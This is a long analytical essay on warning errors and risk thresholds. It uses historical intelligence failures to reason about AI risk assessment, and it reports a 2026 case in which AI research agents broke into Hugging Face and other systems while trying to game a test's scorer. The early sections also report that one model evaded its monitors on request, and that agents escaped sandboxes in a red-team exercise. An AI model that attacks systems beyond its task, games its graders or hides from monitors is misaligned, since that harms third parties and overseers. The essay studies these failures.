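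The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. One agent also copied a small amount of private data to a public page. Agents tried to change some of Hugging Face's code, but the change never reached its products. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network, which the company had to rebuild. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

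The incident was financially small compared with the other cases, and nobody died. It matters mainly for what it revealed about the developer's assumptions. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and the first known case of an automated group of agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents spent most of their effort working out how the automatic scorer judged answers. Early accounts got this purpose partly wrong, including a July report in Fortune (2026) that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's data. The agents could already produce the answers the test asked for, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their marks.

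Some of the test's 898 tasks were impossible, which made matters worse. The agents were very persistent and had no good way to stop when they couldn't finish a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, including the impossible ones, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from these 198.

The independent investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at one week of activity, and had to rely on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say every removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate. OpenAI's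 response to earlier warning signs was outside the investigation's scope, so the account of those signs comes from the company.

### Four chances to stop

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools had noticed unusual activity well before July. The table lists the main occasions, according to the company's two reports.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the problems in July did not learn how significant this was |
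| **27 June** | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| **5 July** | A shared service had failed, and responders found that someone had gained full control of it | Staff took it offline, closed some gaps and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| **19 July** | A security tool flagged more suspicious activity | Staff investigated, stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

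Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice some signs and to act on others. The decision on 27 June is the easiest to question. Suppose that pausing the test would have cost a tenth as much per day as pausing the training of OpenAI's main models, and that staff needed three days to understand what was happening. The break-in later led to a two-week training pause. Even if that pause were the only loss, a three-day stop to the test would have been worthwhile if it had more than about a 2% chance of preventing the break-in. Including the harm to Hugging Face would lower that threshold.

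The people on call had some reason to discount the alert. A test that asks agents to hack software will naturally set off hacking alarms, so an alarm during such a test is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. Guards at the Y-12 nuclear site had similarly learned to expect false alarms. But the responders on 27 June had looked into the alert and knew that the agents were communicating and moving around the network, which was much stronger evidence than the alarm alone.

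When its monitoring system raises the most serious kind of alert, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This applies the "cannot rule out" rule to incidents instead of new models. The rule suits incidents well because a paused experiment can usually restart the next day. Researchers will lose a lot of time if false alarms are frequent, and OpenAI hasn't published how often it expects them.

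### What the ratings left out

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, so it knew the model could help with attacks, but the rating did not prevent the break-in. The company had designed most of its safeguards for customer products, and the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal one that it never meant to release. OpenAI closely watched the internal work it considered most dangerous, including the training of its most advanced models, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running on these tests.

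The developers had also assumed that a model would stop when it reached the limits of its environment. OpenAI wrote in July that earlier models did stop, but that a newer one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its isolated environment. Persistence is useful in a product that works on a task for days, but it made the company's experience with earlier models a poor guide to the newer one. Zeira's success in the spring of 1973 was a similarly poor guide for Israel's commanders that October.

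A third gap was the focus on one model working alone. Wijk and colleagues found that agents working together reached some goals they couldn't have reached separately, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI has since written that agents in July successfully attacked "hardened production environments". This resembles part of its definition of Critical, but OpenAI named Astra as the first model to reach that level. Perhaps no single agent from July would have qualified. If so, a rating based on single agents was too low for a test that ran tens of thousands of them.

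OpenAI now tests whether its models will attack systems they shouldn't, as well as whether they can. It gave agents the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but *Safety overview* also reports that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to, and that it was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Astra's score is weaker evidence of safe behaviour if the model has become harder to monitor.

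### Late disclosures and other incidents

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had discovered this only the day before, so slow detection caused most of the delay. The report of 26 August gave the first full public account of the signs from May and June.

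Anthropic took longer to disclose its incidents. On 30 July it said that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported that month. Anthropic had set the tests up wrongly, so agents meant to attack practice targets could reach real ones. Harmful software from one of its models ran on 15 systems. The two companies made similar mistakes independently, which suggests that the problem was not limited to one careless team. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer.

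OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The number doesn't measure how much harm the agents did, since it could include both failed login attempts and serious break-ins. But a tally of incidents known in July would have been much too low, and anyone who judged the risk in June by the number of publicly known cases would have been relying on a record that the developers had not yet examined.

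### The pauses

OpenAI shut down all work with the internal model on 25 July and later paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. Anthropic stopped its external cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

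The break-in accounts for only part of this cost. OpenAI cited both the break-in and the chance that Astra had reached the Critical level as reasons for slowing down in August. Astra would have needed some of the new security even if the agents had never left their test. As with the Iraq war, attributing the full cost to both the miss and the precautionary rating would count it twice.

Monitoring would have used up much less computing capacity than stopping work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Leaving the computers idle for two weeks therefore wastes about as much computing as monitoring their work for ten weeks. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors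 using what it had learned from the attack. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and nobody acted on an alert on 27 June.

A second pause followed in September, during a public dispute over extinction risk and whether to slow AI development. After a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents succeeded, finding previously unknown software flaws and reaching the live internet, though OpenAI says it found no easy route that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors.

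Outsiders benefited too, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use, and its maintainers have released a corrected version. The episode also suggests that the August pause was too short to make the systems secure, or that OpenAI restarted work before finding the remaining gaps.

On 22 October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, described several more weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

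## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the July 2026 break-in with the older cases and with the American fear of a German atomic bomb in the Second World War. The costs come from different years and cover different things, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Case | Estimate | Truth | Action | Cost | Reversible? | Next error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
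| **German bomb, 1942** (false alarm) | Germany might build one first | Hitler decided against an all-out effort | An American bomb | 0.4% of US output in 1944 | No | None clear |
| **Missile gap, 1960** (false alarm) | 140–200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961 | 4 | Faster missile building | Unknown share of a force of 1,000 Minutemen | Partly | Forecasts of Soviet missiles too low in the mid-1960s |
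| **Israel, spring 1973** (false alarm) | Possible attack within a month | Egypt and Syria postponed it | Military alert | $10–35 million | Yes | The miss in October |
| **Israel, October 1973** (miss) | Low risk of war | Attack on 6 October | Call-up of reserves only that morning | Over 2,000 Israeli dead, about $7 billion | No | Another miss, in 2023 |
| **Swine flu, 1976** (false alarm) | 2–20% chance of a pandemic, which became a certainty | No pandemic | Vaccination of 40 million people | $135 million, several hundred cases of paralysis | Not after injection | Rigid response to mild flu in 2009 |
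| **Iraq, 1990** (miss) | No nuclear weapon before the late 1990s | Much closer to one | War over Kuwait, which wrecked the sites | Little | – | The false alarm of 2002 |
| **11 September 2001** (miss) | Attacks likely, no date or target | Attacks on New York and Washington | Little | 2,977 dead, about $55 billion | No | The false alarm of 2002 |
| **Iraq, 2002** (false alarm) | Hidden weapons and a revived nuclear programme | Almost none of it | Invasion | Well over 100,000 Iraqi dead, $2.9 trillion | No | None clear |
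| **COVID-19, 2020** (miss) | "Very real threat", no probability | 14.9 million excess deaths in two years | Little preparation | $13.8 trillion | No | Too early to know |
| **Hugging Face, 2026** (miss) | Agents would stay inside a test | About 700 attacked another company | Test continued after an alert | At least part of a two-week training pause | Mostly | Too early to know |

### What makes a false alarm expensive

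The Iraq war cost more than 80,000 times as much as Israel's alert in the spring of 1973, even at the highest estimate for the alert, because the two countries responded so differently to their warnings. Israel put its army on alert and later stood it down, while the United States invaded Iraq and occupied it for years. If President Bush had believed every word of the October 2002 estimate but responded with more inspections, his false alarm would have been one of the cheapest in the table. The size of the mistake affects the cost much less. The forecast of Soviet launchers was at least 35 times too high, yet the United States would probably have built most of its missiles anyway.

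Which error costs more varies from case to case. Israel's miss in October 1973 cost about 200 times as much as its false alarm that spring. For the United States, the false alarm over Iraq cost more, since the war cost more than 50 times the direct damage of the September 2001 attacks. These ratios are too high, because a miss costs only what a warning would have saved, and the false alarm was only one cause of the Iraq war. But even a large correction doesn't change which error cost more. If earlier mobilisation would have saved a tenth of the $7 billion, the October miss still cost 20 times as much as the spring alert. If the false alarm over Iraq accounts for a tenth of the war's cost, it still cost about five times as much as the attacks.

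The warning threshold should also be lower for actions that can be reversed. Suppose a precaution costs 1 a month for a year and prevents a loss of 100, and a month's evidence will show whether the threat is real. A government that must commit to the whole year pays 12, so its threshold is 12%. If it can stop after a month, a false alarm costs only 1. If p is the probability that the threat is real, acting then costs 12p + (1 − p) on average, which is less than the expected loss of 100p when p is above about 1.1%.

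A stored vaccine and a paused experiment come close to this. But people have to be willing to stop, and in 1976 officials never decided what evidence would lead them to end the swine flu campaign.

### Blame and overcorrection

Tetlock and Mellers think that blame produces some of these errors, through a process they call "accountability ping-pong". In their account, critics attack an agency for a miss, and the agency lowers its warning threshold. It then issues more false alarms and gets a reputation for crying wolf. To shed that reputation, it raises the threshold, which makes another miss more likely.

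Reforms can swing in the same way. After 2001, reformers pressed the American agencies to share more data, because several of them had each held only part of the relevant information. Critics faulted the CIA for staying out of SIPRNet, a network that many agencies shared. The CIA's decision to stay out looked wise after a soldier in Iraq copied thousands of confidential documents from that network in 2010 and leaked them.

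Tetlock and Mellers also expect blame to make analysts defensive. Analysts who think they will be blamed whatever happens will spend their time justifying old judgements, tell policymakers what they want to hear, and write too vaguely to be proved wrong.

Their remedy is to score the forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An analyst who thinks an event is 60% likely can expect a score of 0.24 if she writes 60% and 0.40 if she claims to be certain, so she does better by reporting what she believes. The score also penalizes the two errors equally. Giving 90% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81, as does giving 10% to one that does. An analyst who inflates a threat to be on the safe side can therefore expect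 a worse score. Politicians who fear misses more than false alarms can apply their own weights to the scores, without asking the analyst to change her estimate.

Scores won't satisfy critics who think the analysts are slanting their work, so Tetlock and Mellers propose bringing those critics into adversarial collaborations, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed for scientific disputes. The two sides agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. In one example, they disagree about whether China's aims are defensive. If its navy then claims islands more aggressively than the "defensive" camp expected, that camp has to lower its confidence by a set amount, perhaps from 90% to 75%. The 1960 argument over Soviet missiles badly needed a rule like this, because Air Force officers never had to say how many photographs of empty fields would count against their belief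 in hidden launchers.

People can also cheat on a score. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes managers at the food company Heinz who earned bonuses only when profits rose each year, and who shifted the timing of shipments to ensure the increase. Analysts could similarly raise their scores by adding easy questions, such as whether it will rain in Phoenix on a summer day. The first agency to publish its scores would also take a risk, because it would expose its mistakes and might do worse than a prediction market. No one knows how much accuracy could improve, and Tetlock and Mellers call their own curves of possible improvement "purely speculative".

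### Do the cases fit?

Only partly. The cases contain nine pairs in which one large error followed another in the same field or in a closely related one. In six of them the error changed direction:

- the missile gap, then forecasts of Soviet missiles that were too low
- those low forecasts, then Team B's high forecast for the Backfire bomber
- Iraq's nuclear programme in 1990, then Iraq in 2002
- the attacks of September 2001, then Iraq in 2002
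- Israel in the spring of 1973, then in October
- the flu of 2009, then COVID-19

In the other three pairs, the same kind of error happened twice: the bomber gap and the missile gap, Israel's misses of 1973 and 2023, and the responses to swine flu in 1976 and 2009. If a coin toss decided the direction of every error, at least six of the nine pairs would show a change about a quarter of the time, so the count is very weak evidence for a cycle. It isn't evidence against one either, because the pairs are few, some overlap, and all come from famous failures.

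Iraq is the best example of an underestimate leading to an overestimate, because analysts in 2002 feared repeating their failure of 1991, when they were surprised by how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced. But that surprise had caused no false alarm for ten years, and the CIA had already misread Iraq's aluminium tubes as centrifuge parts before the attacks of September 2001. Team B's higher estimate of the Soviet threat was a deliberate correction, since its members already thought the intelligence agencies complacent.

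In Israel's case, the problem was praise instead of blame. Zeira's success in May made the commanders trust him too much. A scored record would have helped by showing that success as one result among a hundred.

The remaining sequences may well be coincidence. Eleven years passed between the 2009 flu and COVID-19, and embarrassment over the missile gap was at most one reason for the low forecasts of the 1960s.

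Changing direction can also be good reasoning, as when analysts put less trust in an absence of evidence after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991. It becomes overcorrection only when the threshold or the estimate moves further than the evidence supports, and one dramatic case isn't enough to determine that limit.

### How well officials judge uncertainty

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested officials on questions that he could score. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four colleges, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College, made 63,130 judgements. Each person read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than all other countries combined.

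Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Such overconfidence can lead to either overestimating or underestimating a threat, because the officials gave too much weight to what they believed and too little to what they doubted.

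Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, which is worse. The statements officials rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by making every answer less certain.

He also had some of them, chosen at random, spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Those who did averaged 0.274, and the rest averaged 0.291. About nine-tenths of the gain came from more cautious answers, so the training mostly improved calibration and did little for discrimination. Even with the training, the average official scored worse than someone who answered 50% every time.

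### A bias toward "true"

The officials also leaned toward believing whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and gave each version to different people. For example, some estimated the chance that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and others estimated the chance that Islamic State had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. Friedman suggests that people may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, and that they tend to agree with what they are asked.

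This does not prove that officials exaggerate threats, because a statement can be reassuring. One of Friedman's questions asked whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, and an official who leaned toward "true" on that question would have been too hopeful.

Suppose the evidence supports an 18% chance that Egypt will attack, the threshold for calling up reserves is 20%, and the bias adds five points to whatever the question proposes. Officials asked "Will Egypt attack?" would answer 23% and call up the reserves. If they were instead asked "Is this only an exercise?", they would answer 87%, which leaves a 13% chance of an attack, and they would not call up the reserves.

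The bias does favour false alarms when an agency's questions are mostly about dangers, as they often are. In 2002 analysts asked whether Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges. Friedman thinks they would have done better to divide 100% among centrifuges, rockets and other uses, so that raising the probability of one lowered that of the others. He suggests that the bias may contribute to threat inflation but did not test this. His surveys also collected quick answers to low-stakes questions, mostly about present facts, though the officials were even more overconfident on the smaller number of forecasts.

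### The Canadian forecasts

Analysts who write real reports can do much better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from reports that a Canadian intelligence unit wrote between 2005 and 2011. Experts then checked the outcomes. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074.

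Their main fault was underconfidence. Events that they called likely happened more often than they had said, and events that they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes take this as a sign of professional caution, and argue that overconfidence usually does more harm in intelligence work. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found the same combination of accuracy and underconfidence over roughly a decade of Canadian research.

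About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score clearly, and other forecasts had no numbers. Mandel and Barnes added each group back with middling values, and the average score rose only to 0.090 or 0.097, so leaving them out doesn't explain the result.

A bigger doubt is that the questions may have been easy. Mandel and Barnes quote two forecasts, and both predict little change. One says that two countries will probably not start a war within six months, and the other that two distrustful partners will not form a stronger alliance. Forecasters who habitually predict continuity score well in most years, but Zeira missed a war by doing the same. At 94% accuracy, about 90 of the 1,514 forecasts pointed to the wrong outcome, and the score gives a missed war the same weight as a missed cabinet reshuffle.

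The two groups also did different work. Friedman's officials answered dozens of questions quickly on many subjects, while the Canadians wrote about their own field and had time to think. Other studies of real forecasts give mixed results. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in American estimates, which found serious overconfidence at first and better judgement later.

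The difference matters because the corrections move forecasts in opposite directions. Friedman advises officials to treat events they think unlikely as having a probability closer to 40% than to 10%. Mandel and Barnes improved the Canadian forecasts by making them more extreme, and the simplest version of their correction turns 10% into zero. If the threshold for acting is 5%, a leader who receives a forecast of 10% would act after Friedman's correction but not after Mandel and Barnes's. To choose between them, she needs to know how that office's past forecasts turned out, which most agencies don't record. For catastrophic threats, she should distrust the zero regardless of that record, because Mandel and Barnes's correction reduces the average error across many ordinary events, and a threat rounded down to zero can never justify even a cheap precaution.

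### What the record leaves out

The table can't show how often assessors fail, because it includes only cases where something went badly wrong or nearly did. A thousand forecasts as good as the Canadian ones would include about 60 on the wrong side of 50%, and the public might hear of only the worst two or three.

These cases also distort the comparison between the two errors. A miss becomes famous when people die, but a false alarm usually becomes famous only when someone acted on it with serious consequences. If a ministry worries for a week, sends out a reconnaissance flight and finds nothing, the episode stays obscure. Israel's alert in the spring of 1973 would be just as obscure if war hadn't followed in October. Iraq is therefore a poor guide to the consequences of an average false alarm, and the attacks of 2001 are a poor guide to those of an average miss.

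Averted disasters are even harder to count. In the 1990s many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent years repairing them, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had never been serious. Tetlock and Mellers call the case a "still much-debated" example of a self-negating prophecy, a sound warning that looks wrong because people acted on it.

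The quiet New Year was weak evidence about whether the danger had been real. Suppose the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing serious trouble if the danger was real. A quiet day was then 95% likely if the danger was real and nearly certain if it wasn't. Someone who had put the chance of a real danger at 50% should have lowered it to about 49%. A comparison of similar computers, some repaired and some not, would be much better evidence.

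A false alarm can also cause the threat it warned of. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a population that began to support the Taliban, the Afghan Islamist movement, only because of harsh measures taken against it. An assessor who had called that population hostile would then appear to have been right.

Blame depends on how things turned out, so it repeats these distortions. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments that offer a modest remedy: people judge past decisions more fairly after having to explain how events could have gone the other way. A commission investigating a missed attack could start by writing the report it would have written if the attack had never come.

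### The German bomb

The American atomic bomb project shows that a belief can be false and still reasonable. Many of the scientists who pressed for it, including Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler decided in June 1942 against an all-out effort to build one. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists on the German programme thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other weapons also needed the materials and workers.

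The Americans had very little information about the German programme, but the Bulletin considers the scientists "surely right" to urge the project in 1942. The cost-loss rule supports this. Suppose the project cost 1% of a year's national output, and a German monopoly on the bomb would have cost at least a full year's output. If an American bomb would have prevented all of that loss, the project was justified as long as the chance of a German bomb was above 1%. But an American bomb could only have deterred or answered the use of a German one, so suppose it would have prevented a quarter of the loss. The threshold then rises to 4%, and nobody in 1942 had good grounds for putting the chance of a German bomb that low.

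The project did harm that outweighed the money spent on it. The Bulletin argues that it brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner and sped up the Soviet bomb by creating secrets for the Soviet Union to steal. A planner in 1942 could hardly have put a figure on this harm, but it belongs in the cost of acting and would raise the threshold for acting.

The original reasons for the project also no longer applied by the time the weapon was ready. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped its bombs on Japan in August. Fear of a German bomb justified starting the work in 1942, but finishing the bomb and using it three years later required a different argument. Szilard and Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging the government to act, both came to regret their part. Their regret is understandable, but it doesn't show that they judged badly given what they knew at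 the time.

### Is there a standing error?

Some scholars think that governments lean permanently toward one of the two errors. The Cato Institute chapter argues that they lean toward threat inflation, because a large military programme brings budgets to an agency, contracts to companies and jobs to particular districts, while its cost is spread thinly over all taxpayers. The people who gain have good reason to describe the danger vividly, and hardly anyone else has reason to spend months checking their claims. Those who gain can exaggerate the threat without lying, by describing the worst case and leaving out how unlikely it is.

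The missile gap fits this theory well, since the Air Force gained most from a high estimate and gave the highest one. But the theory is about the United States and depends partly on how safe the country is. Where losing a war can mean conquest, voters and leaders have much stronger reasons to check threat estimates.

Other scholars blame complacency. In their view, which the Cato chapter summarizes before disputing, democracies were complacent while Nazi Germany armed, and the attacks of 2001 came from a "failure of imagination". Albert Wohlstetter made a similar argument when he charged that the CIA underestimated Soviet missiles. There is good reason to expect such errors, because most years resemble the year before. An official who predicts no change is therefore usually right, and it is easy to postpone preparing for something that has never happened.

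People who fear complacency often say that it is better to overestimate an enemy than to underestimate one. Tetlock and Mellers call this the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence. It is a fair argument for a low warning threshold when the response has few downsides. It doesn't justify inflating the estimate itself, because the next official may add a margin for caution to an estimate that already includes one.

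These positions are closer than they look. The Cato chapter also predicts that agencies will neglect threats that don't suit their existing work, and that governments will do little about a danger when no organised group gains from the response. This fits al-Qaeda in 2001, when missile defence had a budget and powerful supporters, and pandemic preparation, which helps everyone a little and has few lobbyists. Similarly, most of OpenAI's safeguards in 2026 guarded against misuse by customers, and few covered its own research agents.

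So it seems more useful to ask whether an agency is assigned to a threat than whether governments are alarmist or complacent by nature. Governments are likely to overestimate a danger that has an established agency, a budget and a familiar enemy, and to underestimate one that no agency is assigned to. Israel in 1973 is the exception. Its Military Intelligence had strong institutional reasons to exaggerate the threat from the Egyptian army, because watching that army was its main job, but its chief still thought the danger was low.

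## Whether AI risk assessors should lean toward alarm or restraint

An AI risk assessor can lean toward alarm by reporting a higher probability of harm or by recommending action at a lower probability. Both produce more false alarms and fewer misses, but a decision-maker can see and correct a low threshold much more easily than an inflated estimate. The two are easy to confuse in AI because the companies that assess the models also choose the safeguards. So it helps to settle who should weigh the harm from false alarms against the harm from misses before asking which should count for more. Philosophers of science argued about almost the same question in the 1950s.

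### Who should weigh the errors

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid weighing the consequences of error. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory needs to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Even the 5% significance level common in statistics is a choice about how often to risk being wrong, and logic doesn't require that number. Rudner wanted scientists to make such choices openly instead of out of habit.

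Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, started from the same point and reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose tests make it 99.5% likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A vet might use it on a pet monkey, while a doctor would refuse to inject it into a child. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, its verdict will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey therefore wanted scientists to report the probability and let the doctor and the vet weigh the losses each would face from a mistake. The problem is worse for a general scientific law, because nobody can list all the decisions that will depend on it.

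Rudner had foreseen this answer. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.5%, and so still has to weigh errors. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and that physics textbooks don't print a probability beside each law. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele later defended Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results.

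AI risk ratings support Steele's argument. A label such as "High" turns a range of probabilities into a yes or a no, and whoever sets the threshold has weighed false alarms against missed threats. A precautionary rating does this deliberately, which is sensible when a company is choosing its own safeguards. It is less helpful to a government making a different decision, because officials can't work back from the label to the evidence. A company could serve both purposes by publishing a probability with the label, even a rough range such as 1% to 10%. Assessors will always make some value judgements, since deciding which dangers to test for is one, but they can keep their own fear of missing a threat from influencing the probability they report.

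### Counting caution twice

Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost 100, and a precaution that would prevent it costs 5. The precaution is worth taking only if the chance of disaster is above 5%, so the minister in charge should not act. Now suppose her assessor triples the estimate to be on the safe side and reports 6%. She then acts, spending 5 to avoid an expected loss of 2.

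The threshold was already 5% rather than 50% because of the size of the disaster. Tripling the estimate has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 1.7%, but without the minister's knowledge. If another office also triples the figure, she will read 18%.

Assessors can drift toward restraint in the same way. An assessor embarrassed by past false alarms might report a 9% risk as 3%, and the minister would then turn down a precaution worth almost twice its cost. The minister could correct an estimate that was too high or too low if she knew exactly how much the assessor had changed it, but then the assessor might as well have given her the original number.

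There is some evidence that building caution into an estimate makes it worse. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studied programs that learn to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, counting a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false diagnosis. It compared training a program with errors on pneumonia patients weighted 99 times as heavily with training it without that weighting and adjusting its predictions afterwards. Adjusting afterwards gave better results at every stage of training, even when the predictions were scored with the 99-to-1 ratio. The study found the same with a second program that sorted ordinary pictures.

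Their explanation is that a program has to learn to tell patients apart as well as choose what to predict. With a 99-to-1 ratio and a standard scoring formula, the best prediction is 50% for a patient with a 1% chance of pneumonia, 92% for one with a 10% chance, and 99% for one with a 50% chance. The last two predictions are so close that the training gives little reward for distinguishing the 10% patient from the 50% one. In the terms used for radar and wolves, building in caution shifted the threshold but also made the program worse at discrimination.

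People don't learn the way these programs do, and two applications don't establish a general law, but something similar happened in 1976. Once health officials had decided that any chance of a pandemic was enough to act on, they had little reason to find out whether the chance was 10% or 1%.

An agency may still want to punish underestimates of rare disasters more heavily when it scores its assessors. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show how to do it without rewarding exaggeration. If q is the true probability and p the reported one, their penalty is

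∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from q to p.

The formula adds up the error over every probability t between the true probability and the reported one, giving more weight to values of t near zero. A larger α makes this weight rise more steeply as t approaches zero. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when someone reports a probability of exactly zero.

With α at 2 and ε small enough to ignore, the penalty is ln(p/q) + q/p − 1. If the truth is 2%, the penalty is zero for reporting 2%, 0.43 for reporting 6%, and 0.90 for reporting 0.67%, so underestimating by a factor of three is penalized about twice as much as overestimating by the same factor. An assessor who thinks the truth is equally likely to be 1% or 3% also does best by reporting 2%, because the extra penalty depends on where an error falls on the scale, not on its direction. The loss function for counting Soviet missiles did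 depend on direction, which moved the best planning figure above the median.

Parulekar and Liu used their rule to compare methods of estimating how often small language models would produce a particular word, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When the rule penalized underestimates heavily, a method that tended to overestimate could score better than a less biased one. So if every available method is unreliable, there is a case for choosing one that errs on the high side. Choosing such a method is different from raising its estimates afterward, and anyone who knows its bias can correct for it. The comparison also requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows for a catastrophe caused by AI.

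### Three responses to one threat

Once the assessor has given an honest probability, the decision-maker can apply the loss function. She usually has several responses to choose from, so "alarm" is too coarse a word for her decision. Suppose a dangerous AI system would cause a loss of 1,000. Monitoring costs 1 and prevents a tenth of the loss, safeguards cost 10 and prevent half, and a pause in development costs 100 and prevents 80%. If the probability of danger is p, the expected total cost is 1,000p for doing nothing, 1 + 900p for monitoring, 10 + 500p for safeguards, and 100 + 200p for a pause.

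| Probability of danger | Do nothing | Monitoring | Safeguards | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5%** | **5** | 5.5 | 12.5 | 101 |
| **2%** | 20 | **19** | 20 | 104 |
| **10%** | 100 | 91 | **60** | 120 |
| **40%** | 400 | 361 | 210 | **180** |

Monitoring is better than doing nothing if the probability that the danger is real is above 1%. Safeguards cost 9 more than monitoring and prevent 400 more in losses if the danger is real, so they are better than monitoring above 9/400, or 2.25%. A pause costs 90 more than safeguards and prevents another 300 in losses, so it is better than safeguards above 90/300, or 30%.

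A pause should be compared with the next best response, but people who argue for one often compare it with doing nothing. In this example, a pause beats doing nothing when the probability of catastrophe is above 12.5%, so at 15% it looks justified by that comparison. But at 15%, safeguards would cost 85 on average, while the pause would cost 130.

Safeguards are the best choice when the estimated risk is between 2.25% and 30%, so two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of ten may still make the same recommendation. The figures below show how much the answer changes with the inputs.

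| What changes | Monitoring beats doing nothing | Safeguards beat monitoring | A pause beats safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 1% | 2.25% | 30% |
| **The loss is 10,000** | 0.1% | 0.225% | 3% |
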